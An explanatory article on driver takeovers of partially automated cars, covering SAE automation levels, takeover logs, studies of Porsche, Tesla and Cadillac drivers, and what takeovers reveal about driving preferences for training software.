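# Why drivers take over from automated driving, and what takeovers reveal about their preferences

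## Partly automated driving and how control returns to the driver

Partial automation is a form of driver assistance in which a car steers and controls its own speed while a person in the driver's seat supervises and remains responsible. The driver can take back control at any moment, and drivers often do, usually without any warning from the car. Sometimes they have to, because the car has reached a junction or an obstacle that its software cannot handle. At other times the software can handle the situation, but the driver would rather go faster or leave more room beside a lorry. Cars can record what happens around each takeover, and engineers have started to use these records to improve driving software, on the theory that a driver who takes over is demonstrating a better way to drive. How far that theory holds depends on why people take over, which is harder to tell from a record than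 it may seem.

### What each level asks of the driver

Most descriptions of automated driving use a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 created by SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. The standard behind the scale, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes systems that merely warn the driver. A car that offers only warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking, is at Level 0.

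A Level 1 system gives continuous help with either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. A Level 2 system, or "partial automation", helps with both at once. At both levels, according to SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022), the person is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and must step in whenever safety requires it. The driver also remains responsible at all times under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which countries in the UN system use to approve Level 2 cars.

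At Level 3, the car does all the driving in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may stop watching the road. The driver's remaining duty is to drive "when the feature requests" (SAE International, 2022). Level 4 and 5 systems never require the person to take over. Waymo's driverless cars, which TechSpot contrasted with Tesla's supervised system, operate at Level 4 within mapped areas.

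Nearly all the driving automation a private buyer could get in 2026 was Level 1 or 2. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise reached Ireland in November. The Irish Times tested it on Dublin's M50 motorway and found that it monitored the driver better than it monitored the road (*‘Pretty dumb for smart tech’*, 2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) follows a whole route, including city streets, but is also Level 2. Tesla has had to change the name in the UK and Europe, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. Mercedes-Benz already sells a comparable system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in China and plans to bring it to Germany and the US in the first half of 2027, according to Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (2026).

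Carmakers have been pulling back from Level 3 in Europe. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 快科技, says that BMW planned to drop its Level 3 option from the 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved its own system. It attributes the retreat to high cost and to the few situations in which drivers could use the feature. Carmakers have shifted their effort to more ambitious Level 2 systems, nicknamed "Level 2++". UN delegates endorsed wider rules for these systems in January 2026, over the objections of road-safety campaigners (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). The typical automated car of the next few years will therefore do more of the driving but still need somebody to supervise it, so there will be many takeovers.

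### Kinds of takeover

An intervention is any driver input that changes what an active system is doing, such as raising the cruise-control speed by 5 km/h. A takeover is an intervention in which the driver takes back control of speed, steering or both, whether for two seconds or for the rest of the trip. If the system stays on throughout, the takeover is an override. Disengagement is the moment the automation switches off, and either the driver or the system can cause it.

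Sources differ in what they count as an override or takeover, which matters when comparing studies. UN Regulation 171 uses "driver override" for any temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission, even if assistance does not resume by itself afterward. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, count only a logged switch from on to off as a takeover. Their data would therefore have no separate entry for an accelerator press that leaves the system on, although such a press is a takeover in the ordinary sense and may reveal something about the driver's preferences.

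Takeovers also differ in who starts them. In a system-initiated takeover, the driver responds to a takeover request, a warning to resume control. (SAE International's *Automated driving*, an older summary of the levels, uses the term "request to intervene".) In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver resumes control without such a warning. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) notes that driver-initiated takeovers are much more common at Levels 1 and 2. A car can also request a takeover because the driver is inattentive, even when it can handle the situation. Under the UN rules, a driver who looks away for five seconds gets a warning to look back at the road. If the driver ignores it, the car escalates the warning within three seconds and, at most five seconds after that, instructs the driver to take control. A takeover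 at that point has little to do with how the car was driving.

Every system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions its maker built it for. A takeover is mandatory outside that domain and voluntary where the system could have carried on. Schwager and colleagues studied a Level 1 function in production Porsches that controls only speed. It reads speed limits and road shape from a map, slows for bends and roundabouts, and follows the car in front. Red lights and give-way junctions are outside its domain, so the driver has to brake for them. These takeovers are mandatory, but the driver still initiates them, because a simple system often can't detect that it has left its domain.

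Required takeovers are harder to distinguish from voluntary ones when the car is within its domain but has bad information. Schwager and colleagues put these cases in a separate category, between takeovers required by the system's design and those that express a personal preference. If the radar has missed a car ahead, the driver must brake, and it would be wrong to call that voluntary. If the camera has misread an 80 speed-limit sign as 70, the driver could tolerate the lower speed. A sensible test is probably whether it would have been acceptable not to intervene, though applying it takes some judgement about what would have happened.

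### Brake, accelerator, wheel, button

The automation responds differently depending on which control the driver touches. The table compares the UN rules for Level 2 systems with the Tesla system described in the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model Y owner's manual.

| Input or event | UNECE rules | Tesla's system | Does the system stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control, which returns only after a separate driver action | Cancels | Speed control stops; steering help may continue in some cars |
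| Accelerator | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards | Raises the speed; not among the listed ways to cancel | Usually yes |
| Steering wheel | Overrides steering help; small corrections may leave it running | Taking over the steering cancels | Varies by car |
| Button or stalk | Driver can switch off at any time | Pressing the scroll button cancels | No |
| Set-speed change | Driver can choose a maximum speed | Rolling the scroll wheel changes the maximum speed | Yes; an intervention but no takeover |
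| Switch-off by the system | Help ends in a controlled way, with notice to the driver | Alert and chime, for instance when something blocks a camera | No, or stand-by |

Cars differ most in how they respond to the driver's steering. The UN rules cap the force needed to override the system's steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and let makers keep assistance on during a minor correction, such as a swerve round a pothole. Some makers go further and use the driver's steering as guidance for the system. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, praised the Mercedes system for letting drivers nudge the car through situations that rival systems would struggle with. The same movement of the wheel could therefore end assistance in one car and guide the system in another.

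The usual rules for taking back control can also change in an emergency. Gear Live (2026) reported that when a recent version of Tesla's software swerves to avoid a crash, pressing the accelerator has no effect, and braking slows the car without cancelling the manoeuvre. The driver can cancel it only by steering firmly against the car.

Set-speed changes have a modest effect, but they deserve more attention because they are the closest drivers come to stating a preference outright. In the US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers can go further and use the scroll wheel to choose a driving style, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which drives fastest and changes lanes most. Drivers can therefore express a preference, for example by picking "Hurry", without taking over.

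### What a takeover log contains, and who keeps it

A takeover log is the stored record of video, vehicle motion, system state and driver input around a takeover. Wang and Zhou have published a large one, ADAS-TO, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance package that can either drive the car itself or just listen in while the factory system does; about two-thirds of the clips show factory systems. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, ten on either side of disengagement. It holds:

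- video of the road ahead, at 20 frames a second
- speed, acceleration, steering angle, and the driver's use of the pedals and wheel
- whether the automation was on, and in many cases what acceleration and path it was commanding
- the position of the lane lines, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

Researchers can use the last of these to calculate how urgent the approach to another car was, for example as time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed.

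The log needs separate timestamps for the driver's first action and for disengagement. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the system was still on. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each car's software handles the input. Still, anyone who looks only at the moment of disengagement will attribute some of the driver's own braking to the system. In one closely screened group of 308 disengagements, 12 had no recorded driver input from ten seconds before disengagement to two seconds after.

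Such a log doesn't record the reason for the takeover, so Schwager and colleagues asked the drivers. Their 17 drivers, all recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week with the speed-control function on. After each intervention, they recorded a voice note about what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted instead. The researchers matched the notes to the car's data. The method is slow and would be hard to run on a million cars, but it gives something close to the true reasons for the interventions.

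Logs from research fleets like these are the most openly available. The older MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study covers 122 participants and 511,000 miles, though its designers set out to record general driving rather than takeovers specifically. The European L3Pilot project has released processed indicators instead of the raw events.

Regulators hold much less data than manufacturers do. The original text of Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report at least once a year. The report must cover at least serious crashes, distance driven, and how many times the system switched itself off and why. It need not include takeovers initiated by drivers. The only required item that relates to drivers' wishes is the share of distance they drive with their chosen speed set above the limit the car has detected. Manufacturers keep the detailed records behind these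 totals and are also best placed to train software on them.

### Preferences and the vocabulary of machine learning

A preference here means a driver's ranking of the ways the car could drive in a given situation. The ranking must be expressed in numbers for a computer to use it, usually through a reward function, a formula that scores each way of driving.

Take a bend 100 metres long with a radius of 100 metres, and suppose that a driver cares about only two things, the time it takes and the sideways pull. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by the radius. At 50 km/h the bend takes 7.2 seconds and the pull is 1.9 m/s²; at 60 km/h it takes 6.0 seconds and the pull is 2.8 m/s². A simple reward function would be

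score = −(time) − w × (sideways acceleration)²

where the weight w stands for how much this driver minds being pushed sideways. With w at 0.1, the faster speed scores higher. With w at 0.5, the slower one does. The two speeds tie at about 0.3. Learning a driver's preferences then amounts to estimating w, or in a realistic model a few dozen such weights, from what the driver does.

The policy is the rule or trained network that chooses the car's next action or path from sensor data. An engineer can build one by searching for the actions that a reward function scores highest. Imitation learning doesn't use a reward function. It adjusts the policy to match recordings of people driving, until its output is close to what the people did in the same situations. Schwager and colleagues mention a variant, interactive imitation learning, that uses corrections, such as takeovers, that a person makes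 while the system is running.

### One press of the accelerator

Suppose the Porsche function slows for a bend and the driver feels that it has slowed too early. The driver presses the accelerator, holds the higher speed through the bend and lifts off, and the function resumes. Schwager and colleagues recorded a similar event, in which a driver was unhappy with how slowly the car took one bend and pressed the accelerator in the next.

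There is a decent case for treating the press as information about the driver's preferences. The bend was within the function's domain, and nothing forced the driver to act. The driver had just felt how the car took the bend and made a small effort to change it. In the terms above, the driver's way should score higher than the car's in that situation, and if the choice really was between 50 and 60 km/h, w is below 0.3 for this driver.

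But the same pedal trace has other explanations. The map might have had the wrong speed limit, in which case the driver was correcting an error and might have been content with the function when it worked as designed. A van might have been close behind. The driver might have been late that morning and happy with 50 km/h on any other. The press might also have been unintended; drivers in the Porsche study said 77 of their 3,335 interventions were accidental. Even if the driver was expressing a preference, the trace may not show which one, because a driver who wants to brake later and a driver who wants more speed in the bend itself may press the pedal at the same point. In the recorded case, the researchers could write down "higher speed wanted" with some confidence because they had the driver's voice note. Without a voice note, repetition helps a little. If the same driver presses at the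 same bend on four mornings out of five, with nobody behind, the van and the late start become poor explanations, but a wrong speed limit in the map would produce the same pattern.

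## The reasons drivers give for taking over

The best count of drivers' reasons comes from the voice notes in the Porsche study. Schwager and colleagues began with 26 commuters but dropped nine because of problems such as poor voice notes and faulty data loggers. The remaining 17 made 165 drives in southwestern Germany, covering 4,334 km in 92.8 hours. They intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes, which is about 20 times on a typical half-hour drive.

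The researchers chose conditions in which drivers would feel free to correct the car. In pre-tests, people who were new to the function or didn't know the road had driven more cautiously, so the study used people who knew both the function and the route. The researchers also preferred country roads, because on a motorway the function does little except follow the car in front, and in town other traffic keeps interrupting it. Motorways made up 14% of the distance and towns 26%. The researchers told the drivers to use the function as much as possible, take over whenever they felt the need, and then hand control back.

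### What the Porsche drivers wanted

Some commutes were longer than others, so the researchers calculated the percentages for each driver and then averaged them. On average, 53.7% of a driver's interventions were adjustments to suit their taste, 27.7% dealt with situations outside the function's design domain, and 12.3% corrected wrong information from the map or sensors.

| Reason | Share | Most common form |
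|---|---|---|
| **Personal preference** | **53.7%** | |
| Speed on a straight road | 25.6% | Raising the set speed slightly above the limit (64% of these) |
| Speed before or in a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% | Going faster at a roundabout (32%) |
| Timing of speed changes at a new limit | 10.3% | Speeding up before a higher limit begins (69%) |
| Strength of acceleration | 2.3% | Pulling away harder after a turn or roundabout |
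| Behaviour behind another car | 1.1% | Closing the gap in stop-and-go traffic |
| **System limits** | **27.7%** | Braking at give-way junctions (47%) and red lights (25%) |
| **Wrong input data** | **12.3%** | |
| Error about the vehicle ahead | 7.0% | Braking for a vehicle the sensors had missed (47%) |
| Wrong speed limit or map data | 5.3% | No breakdown available |
| **Accidental, unknown or other** | **6.0%** | |

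The 53.7% attributed to preference includes changes to the set speed, which are interventions but not takeovers. These changes make up nearly three-quarters of the straight-road adjustments. Without them, preference accounts for only about 43% of the remaining cases, which is still the largest group but no longer a majority.

Many of these preferences also involved breaking the speed limit. The function keeps to the limit and waits for the sign before speeding up, while drivers often wanted to go a little faster or accelerate before reaching the sign. By a rough calculation, speed increases on straight roads and early accelerations together make up more than half of all preference interventions. A manufacturer could learn this preference quite easily from the data and still be unwilling, or not allowed, to build it into the car.

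Drivers disagreed about how fast the car should take turns. Of all the adjustments for bends, turns and roundabouts, 21.2% were for a lower speed at a turn and 21.0% were for a higher one. Averaging these corrections would suggest that the car's speed was about right. But at roundabouts, requests for more speed outnumbered requests for less by about nine to one, so a single change to the function might please most of the drivers who intervened there.

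Only 1.1% of interventions concerned the way the car followed other vehicles. However, drivers could change the following gap with a lever, and the researchers didn't analyse those changes. The study also included little motorway driving, where following matters most. The low figure therefore doesn't show that drivers were happy with adaptive cruise control in general.

In about a quarter of the errors about the vehicle ahead, the car was still responding to a vehicle that had turned off or changed lanes. A driver who presses the accelerator at that point looks impatient in the pedal data, but the driver's voice note shows that the road was clear.

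### Differences between drivers, and their satisfaction

A few drivers made most of certain kinds of corrections. Five of the 17 made more than half of the early accelerations towards a higher limit, and six made over 80% of the late decelerations towards a lower one. Only three ever used the lever to set a speed below the limit, and two never set one above it. Some of this variation reflects the routes, since a driver whose commute has no sharp bends can't correct the car's speed in one. But all drivers encounter changes of speed limit, so the differences there are probably a matter of taste. The same driver's taste can also vary from one occasion to another. *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the same recordings, found that drivers were seldom consistent enough to justify a general change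 in how the function drives.

After their week with the car, nine drivers said they were satisfied with the function, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. All 17 agreed that having to intervene less would make them more satisfied. Schwager and colleagues also found that drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. The Spearman correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60 (p = 0.011), on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

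The correlation was −0.53 for interventions inside the design domain and −0.32, which was not statistically significant, for those outside it, such as braking for a red light. The researchers suggest that drivers may be more forgiving when they know the system wasn't built for a situation. This is plausible, but 17 people are too few to establish it. With so few people, a measured correlation of −0.32 is compatible with a true value between roughly −0.7 and 0.2, which includes −0.53.

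The correlation also doesn't show that interventions cause dissatisfaction. A fussy driver might both correct the car more often and rate it lower, however it drove. A better test is to change the driving function and see whether the same people become more satisfied. A later Porsche trial, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), takes this approach.

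The study has other limits. Its drivers were Porsche employees, who may have been unusually keen on driving. Because the Level 1 function left the steering to them, they could never object to the car's position in the lane. Inviting them to intervene freely probably raised the number of interventions, while asking them to record a note each time may have lowered it. I trust the finding that preference is a common reason for intervening, at least on roads like these, much more than the exact figure of 53.7%.

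### What Tesla drivers describe

Drivers have more possible reasons to take over when the car also steers itself. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, which is for motorways, and FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. The interviewees explained in their own words whether and why they switched the systems off, and when the systems switched themselves off.

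The researchers used the answers to build what they call a triadic model, made up of the driver, the automation and other people. The model sorts the reasons by where they arise. It treats the driver and the automation as equals in that either can end the assistance in response to what the other is doing.

Some reasons concern the driver and have little to do with how the car drives. People took over because they were in a hurry, because the trip was too short to bother with automation, or because they enjoyed driving on a mountain road. Several switched FSD Beta off when they were tired because they found that supervising the software took more concentration than driving.

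A larger group of reasons concerns what the driver thinks of the automation. Interviewees complained of sudden braking on an empty road, jerky steering, pointless lane changes and hesitant creeping at junctions. Others objected simply because the car drove differently from them. One thought the car could probably have taken the corners safely, but said "it doesn't drive like me".

Drivers also took over before anything had gone wrong, because they expected the system to fail. One described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate properly, and said, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. Such takeovers are therefore hard to classify as mandatory or voluntary.

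Drivers took over for social reasons that a camera would be unlikely to reveal, such as a passenger's discomfort, their own embarrassment, or the risk of angering somebody behind them. One interviewee switched off FSD Beta near a woman standing on a corner with her dog. The interviewee thought a collision was unlikely but worried that the car would make a silly-looking turn in front of the woman. An analyst watching video of this takeover, with a pedestrian at a junction, would almost certainly attribute it to safety.

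The last part of the model covers how the car monitors the driver. Autopilot could switch off if its sensors found too little force on the steering wheel, and some users said this happened even when they were holding it. Too much force could also switch it off by accident. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, describes a field study in which many Autopilot users learned the timing of the attention reminders and acted just in time to stop them escalating. Some used the time in between for distracting activities. A driver who gives the wheel a small tug may therefore be responding to the monitoring system, not trying to change the car's path.

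Interviews can also reveal why some drivers don't use the automation at all, which Nordhoff and De Winter count as disengagement. One driver's car braked from about 80 to 40 mph on a clear interstate, and the driver then left the system off for roughly a month. A manufacturer that tracked only the number of takeovers would have recorded none that month and might have concluded that the driver was becoming more satisfied. Other drivers deliberately tested each new software release on the same difficult stretches of road to find its limits. Their takeovers would make those stretches look worse than they are for ordinary users.

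However, the interviews don't show how often each reason applies. The published list includes anything mentioned at least five times but doesn't show which reasons are more common, so driving for fun appears alongside steering into adjacent traffic. People also tend to remember frightening events better than dull ones, so a set-speed change of 5 km/h is unlikely to come up. One of the two researchers coded all the answers, which leaves more room for personal judgement than if two people had coded them separately.

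The sample was also unusual, because Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media. Of the respondents, 91% were men and 30% were engineers, and the average age was 42. Forum members are probably more tolerant of faults than other owners, more interested in them, and better at describing them. The interviews also concern an early test version of software that Tesla has since changed a great deal. They are most useful as a list of possible reasons for taking over, many of which (such as embarrassment, tiredness, or a nervous passenger) don't depend on the software version.

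### Takeovers on American highways

Researchers at MIT have recorded takeovers during people's normal driving, without asking for a reason each time. In one study, Pnina Gershon and colleagues lent each of 14 people a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car had Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system for mapped highways. According to Automotive News' *MIT study sheds light on how real-life drivers actually use GM's Super* (2021), the participants drove more than 22,000 miles and there were 5,343 transfers of control, some of which involved neither Super Cruise nor adaptive cruise control.

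The team classified 428 complete disengagements using an older theory that divides driving into three levels of decision. A strategic takeover serves the plan for the trip, for example when the driver gets ready to leave the highway. A manoeuvre takeover lets the driver do something specific, such as pass a slower car. In a control takeover, the driver adjusts to what another road user is doing. The drivers almost never took over because they perceived a risk. Mostly they wanted to do something this version of Super Cruise couldn't, such as change lanes, or they liked to drive for a while. Gershon had expected people to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway, and was surprised by how often they switched back and forth.

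Drivers still take over to change lanes even when the car can do it for them. *Characterizing the use of Tesla’s Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), another MIT study, examined 5,154 lane changes by 19 Tesla drivers. They changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it, although they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. The counts don't show why. The drivers may have found the automatic lane change too slow or too cautious, or they may just have found it easier to turn the wheel.

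In the Cadillac study, the system handing control to the driver accounted for less than 1% of the transfers. *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a later paper by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, reports 265 disengagements started by Super Cruise in 5,514 miles, or one every 21 miles. Both studies had 14 drivers, the same car and month-long loans, so the apparent conflict probably comes from how they define a transfer. In 89% of the disengagements analysed in the later paper, adaptive cruise control stayed on and the driver had to resume only the steering. If the remaining 11% is typical of all 265, about 29 were complete handovers, which is roughly 0.5% of the 5,343 transfers in the Cadillac study.

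Drivers sometimes caused even these system-initiated events, for example by accelerating beyond what the cruise control's brakes could handle. Other triggers included sensor failures and construction zones. Drivers often seem not to have known why the system had switched off. In the five seconds after a disengagement, the share of glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%, while the share at the instruments rose from 8% to 27%. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were probably looking for an explanation. The researchers left analysis of the different reasons for the switch-offs to future work.

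MIT's studies of Autopilot likewise contain mainly routine events. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) examined disengagements that the driver chose to make, and *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analyzed 290 of these, all non-critical. Near-crashes are rare in everyday driving, so a study of a dozen or so people will record few of them.

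The largest of the MIT comparisons covers both cars. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, took 214 Super Cruise takeovers and 525 Autopilot takeovers, from eight drivers of each system. A clustering algorithm grouped them by how the vehicle moved in the ten seconds after disengagement. It repeatedly merged the most similar events, and the researchers then inspected the result to decide how many groups to keep. They settled on four types for Super Cruise, and the same four plus one more for Autopilot. (The published Autopilot groups add up to 524, one short of the total.)

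| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 324 | Highway speed, with little change in speed or steering |
| Braking | 52 | 119 | Fairly high speed, then strong braking |
| Accelerating | 12 | 42 | About 25 mph in close traffic, then strong acceleration |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7 | 25 | Under 20 mph, then braking and marked steering |
| Right swerve | – | 14 | About 14 mph, then a large steering movement to the right |

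The map data explain many takeovers of the first two types. With either system, about 40% of normal takeovers came within a minute of the car leaving the main road. In braking takeovers, the exit was usually closer, about 15 seconds away on average. A driver who takes over to leave the highway may have been content with the car's driving until then.

Takeovers in which the driver accelerated look more like signs of dissatisfaction with the automation. Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph in the ten seconds beforehand, compared with 3.1 mph before normal takeovers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the driver considered the braking excessive. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it is based on only 12 events, and nobody asked the drivers why they took over. All 16 drivers were men, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

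### Why the shares differ

The Porsche drivers mostly took over because they disagreed with the car's speed, and the Cadillac drivers mostly took over to change lanes or leave the highway. Much of this difference comes from the roads. A country commute has bends, roundabouts and frequent changes of speed limit, where the driver can disagree with the car's speed. A highway has fewer of these but many slower vehicles to pass. Gershon warned against applying the Super Cruise results to other systems, and the same caution is sensible for other kinds of road.

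The results also depend on which takeovers each study counts. Schwager and colleagues included brief presses of the accelerator and changes of set speed. Yang and colleagues required at least ten seconds of automation followed by ten seconds of manual driving, which excludes most quick corrections. Wang and Zhou, whose collection is much larger, wanted to study lane keeping and car following, so they removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and clips with an unclear context. This left 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers. The share of planned manoeuvres in the remaining clips would be almost zero purely because of this filter.

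AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, had professional testers drive several cars in heavy traffic for an average of 342 miles each and note every occasion on which the assistance performed badly. There was one every 9.1 minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of them. Problems occurred about every 7 minutes in cars that require hands on the wheel and every 20 minutes in hands-free ones. The most common was a poor response to another car cutting in, followed by poor lane centring. In the Porsche results, cut-ins are only part of a small remainder within system limits. But AAA's testers were looking for faults in dense traffic and had no reason to record wanting to go 5 km/h faster.

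The design of the steering assistance affects which driver actions are counted as takeovers. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars about steering while the assistance is on. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept centring the car in its lane when the driver steered within it, while Tesla's and General Motors' systems stopped. If drivers of all four makes moved slightly to the left when passing a lorry, for the same reason, a log of disengagements would contain many of these moves for Tesla and General Motors and none for Ford and Nissan. The design may also change how drivers behave, because they have less reason to make a small correction if they must switch the system back on afterwards. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* makes a related argument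 for the Ford and Nissan approach.

Finally, each type's share of interventions depends on how many interventions of other types there are. If Porsche's function handled red lights and give-way junctions perfectly, and drivers behaved exactly as before elsewhere, about 20 of every 100 interventions would disappear. Preference would then account for 67% of the remainder instead of 54%, even though drivers' preferences had not changed. In practice, some drivers would dislike how the car braked for the lights, which would add a new kind of preference intervention. It is therefore safer to compare systems by the number of interventions of each type per hour or per kilometre, on similar roads, than by each type's share.

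## When a takeover has several causes

Researchers who count takeovers usually record a single reason for each one. This keeps the totals simple, but it misleads when the driver acted only because several things combined. Suppose a car cuts in ahead on a wet evening, and the driver, who has slept badly, brakes. The cut-in is the trigger, the event just before the takeover. The rain is a background condition. It had been falling for an hour without making the driver brake, but it lengthens stopping distances. The tiredness is part of the driver's state, which also includes hurry, mood and trust in the car. A researcher watching the video would probably write "cut-in", and the cut-in did make the driver brake. But on a dry road, or after a good night's sleep, the same driver might have left the braking to the car.

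Causes can also affect one another. Rain makes some drivers more cautious, and it can stop a camera from detecting a vehicle pulling in, which gives the driver a second reason to brake. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) sorts the first reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California had to file. In one case, a test car was merging by itself when another vehicle suddenly came in front of it, and the perception software missed that vehicle. The paper lists this case under "emergencies", but it lists a very similar one, in which the software failed to recognise a vehicle pulling out of a car park, under "software limitations".

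### A cut-in in the rain

An invented example shows how much two causes together can change the chance of a takeover. It uses log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Statisticians often model yes-or-no events with log-odds because they can add up the effects of many causes without getting a chance above 100%. Log-odds of L correspond to a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

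Suppose the log-odds that a driver takes over on a stretch of road are normally −4. A cut-in adds 2, and rain adds 1.5.

| Situation (invented figures) | Log-odds | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, no cut-in | −4 | 1.8% |
| Rain only | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Cut-in only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Cut-in and rain | −0.5 | 37.8% |

Alone, the cut-in raises the chance of a takeover by 10.1 percentage points and the rain raises it by 5.8. If these increases added up, the chance with both would be 17.7%, less than half the figure in the table. The table's figure is higher because each cause multiplies the odds, the cut-in by about 7.4 and the rain by about 4.5. Rain therefore raises the chance much more when there is also a cut-in. The driver's state works the same way. If nervousness adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises the chance from 1.8% to 4.7% on the quiet dry road, but from 37.8% to 62.2% in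 the wet cut-in.

A statistician might still say that rain and cut-ins don't interact here, because rain adds 1.5 to the log-odds whether or not there is a cut-in. Whether two causes "interact" therefore depends partly on whether their effects are measured in log-odds or in percentages. If spray also hid the other car's brake lights, the combination might add a further 0.5 to the log-odds, and the chance of a takeover would be 50%.

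It is also hard to say whether the rain or the cut-in is "the cause". Out of 1,000 cut-ins on a wet road, about 378 would end in a takeover. Without the cut-in there would have been 76 takeovers, and on a dry road there would have been 119. If neither factor ever prevents a takeover, 80% of the 378 needed the cut-in and 68% needed the rain. These shares add up to 148% because at least 48% of the takeovers needed both. A researcher who always records the most recent event as the cause would attribute every takeover to the cut-in and none to the rain.

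An engineer working on the car's response to cut-ins could reasonably call the cut-in the cause, and a road authority planning better drainage could reasonably call the rain the cause. Somebody trying to learn the driver's preferences needs to know whether the driver would have taken over if the car had handled the same cut-in differently in the same rain. A driver who trusts no automation on wet roads would have braked anyway, so that takeover reveals little about how the car should respond to cut-ins.

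An experiment could check how real causes combine by putting the same drivers through all four situations and counting how often they took over without a request. Simulator studies do vary several conditions at once, but much of this work measures how well or how quickly people take over, and a driver who responds slowly to a warning may still be quick to intervene unasked. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, describe an experiment by Du and colleagues in which drivers performed worse under heavy mental workload, with little time available, and in dense oncoming traffic. Wang and Zhou cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies on how such factors affect the time a takeover needs. Zhang and colleagues also note that people perceive less risk in a simulator than on the road, which matters here because perceived risk is probably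 a large part of why a driver brakes when another car cuts in on a wet road.

### Asking the driver

The most direct way to recover the causes is to ask the driver soon afterwards, as the Porsche researchers did with their voice notes. In one example from *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the speed limit dropped twice in quick succession, and the driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed. The driver explained in the voice note that all four presses were because the car should have slowed down later and more smoothly. A program that treated each press separately would have recorded four complaints, and it might have recorded the resulting jerky speed profile as the driver's preference.

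Drivers know what they wanted, but their accounts of what else contributed to the takeover are less reliable. They tend to mention a change, such as a van pulling in, and leave out constant conditions, such as rain. They also can't tell whether the car had failed to detect the van or was about to brake for it.

A car can ask drivers why they took over, through its screen or microphone, which would reach far more people than a research team could. But if the menu accepts only one reason, each takeover is again reduced to a single label. It would be more useful to let drivers choose several reasons, and to ask occasionally whether they would have taken over on a dry road or with more time to spare. Each extra question is a nuisance, though, and some drivers will press any button that dismisses it.

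### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report each year on disengagements from autonomous mode that followed a technical failure or were needed for safety. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required them to state the type of road, who started each disengagement, and the facts behind it, in language a non-technical reader could understand. The reports exclude cars below Level 3, so they contain nothing from ordinary owners of partly automated cars. The people taking over were mostly test drivers at work, so being late would seldom have given them a reason to press the accelerator.

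Zhang and colleagues built software to extract causes from 14,282 of these reports, covering 2014 to 2020. They converted scanned pages into text and removed descriptions of fewer than five words. Three student workers then marked the words that named a cause or an effect, and sorted the causes into nine groups, such as perception, planning and the test driver. The researchers trained a language model to do the same. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model marks wrong words or misses right ones. The best version scored 0.90 at finding causes and effects. With less training on the reports, a model scored 0.82 at that task, and one that also had to assign each cause to a group scored 0.75.

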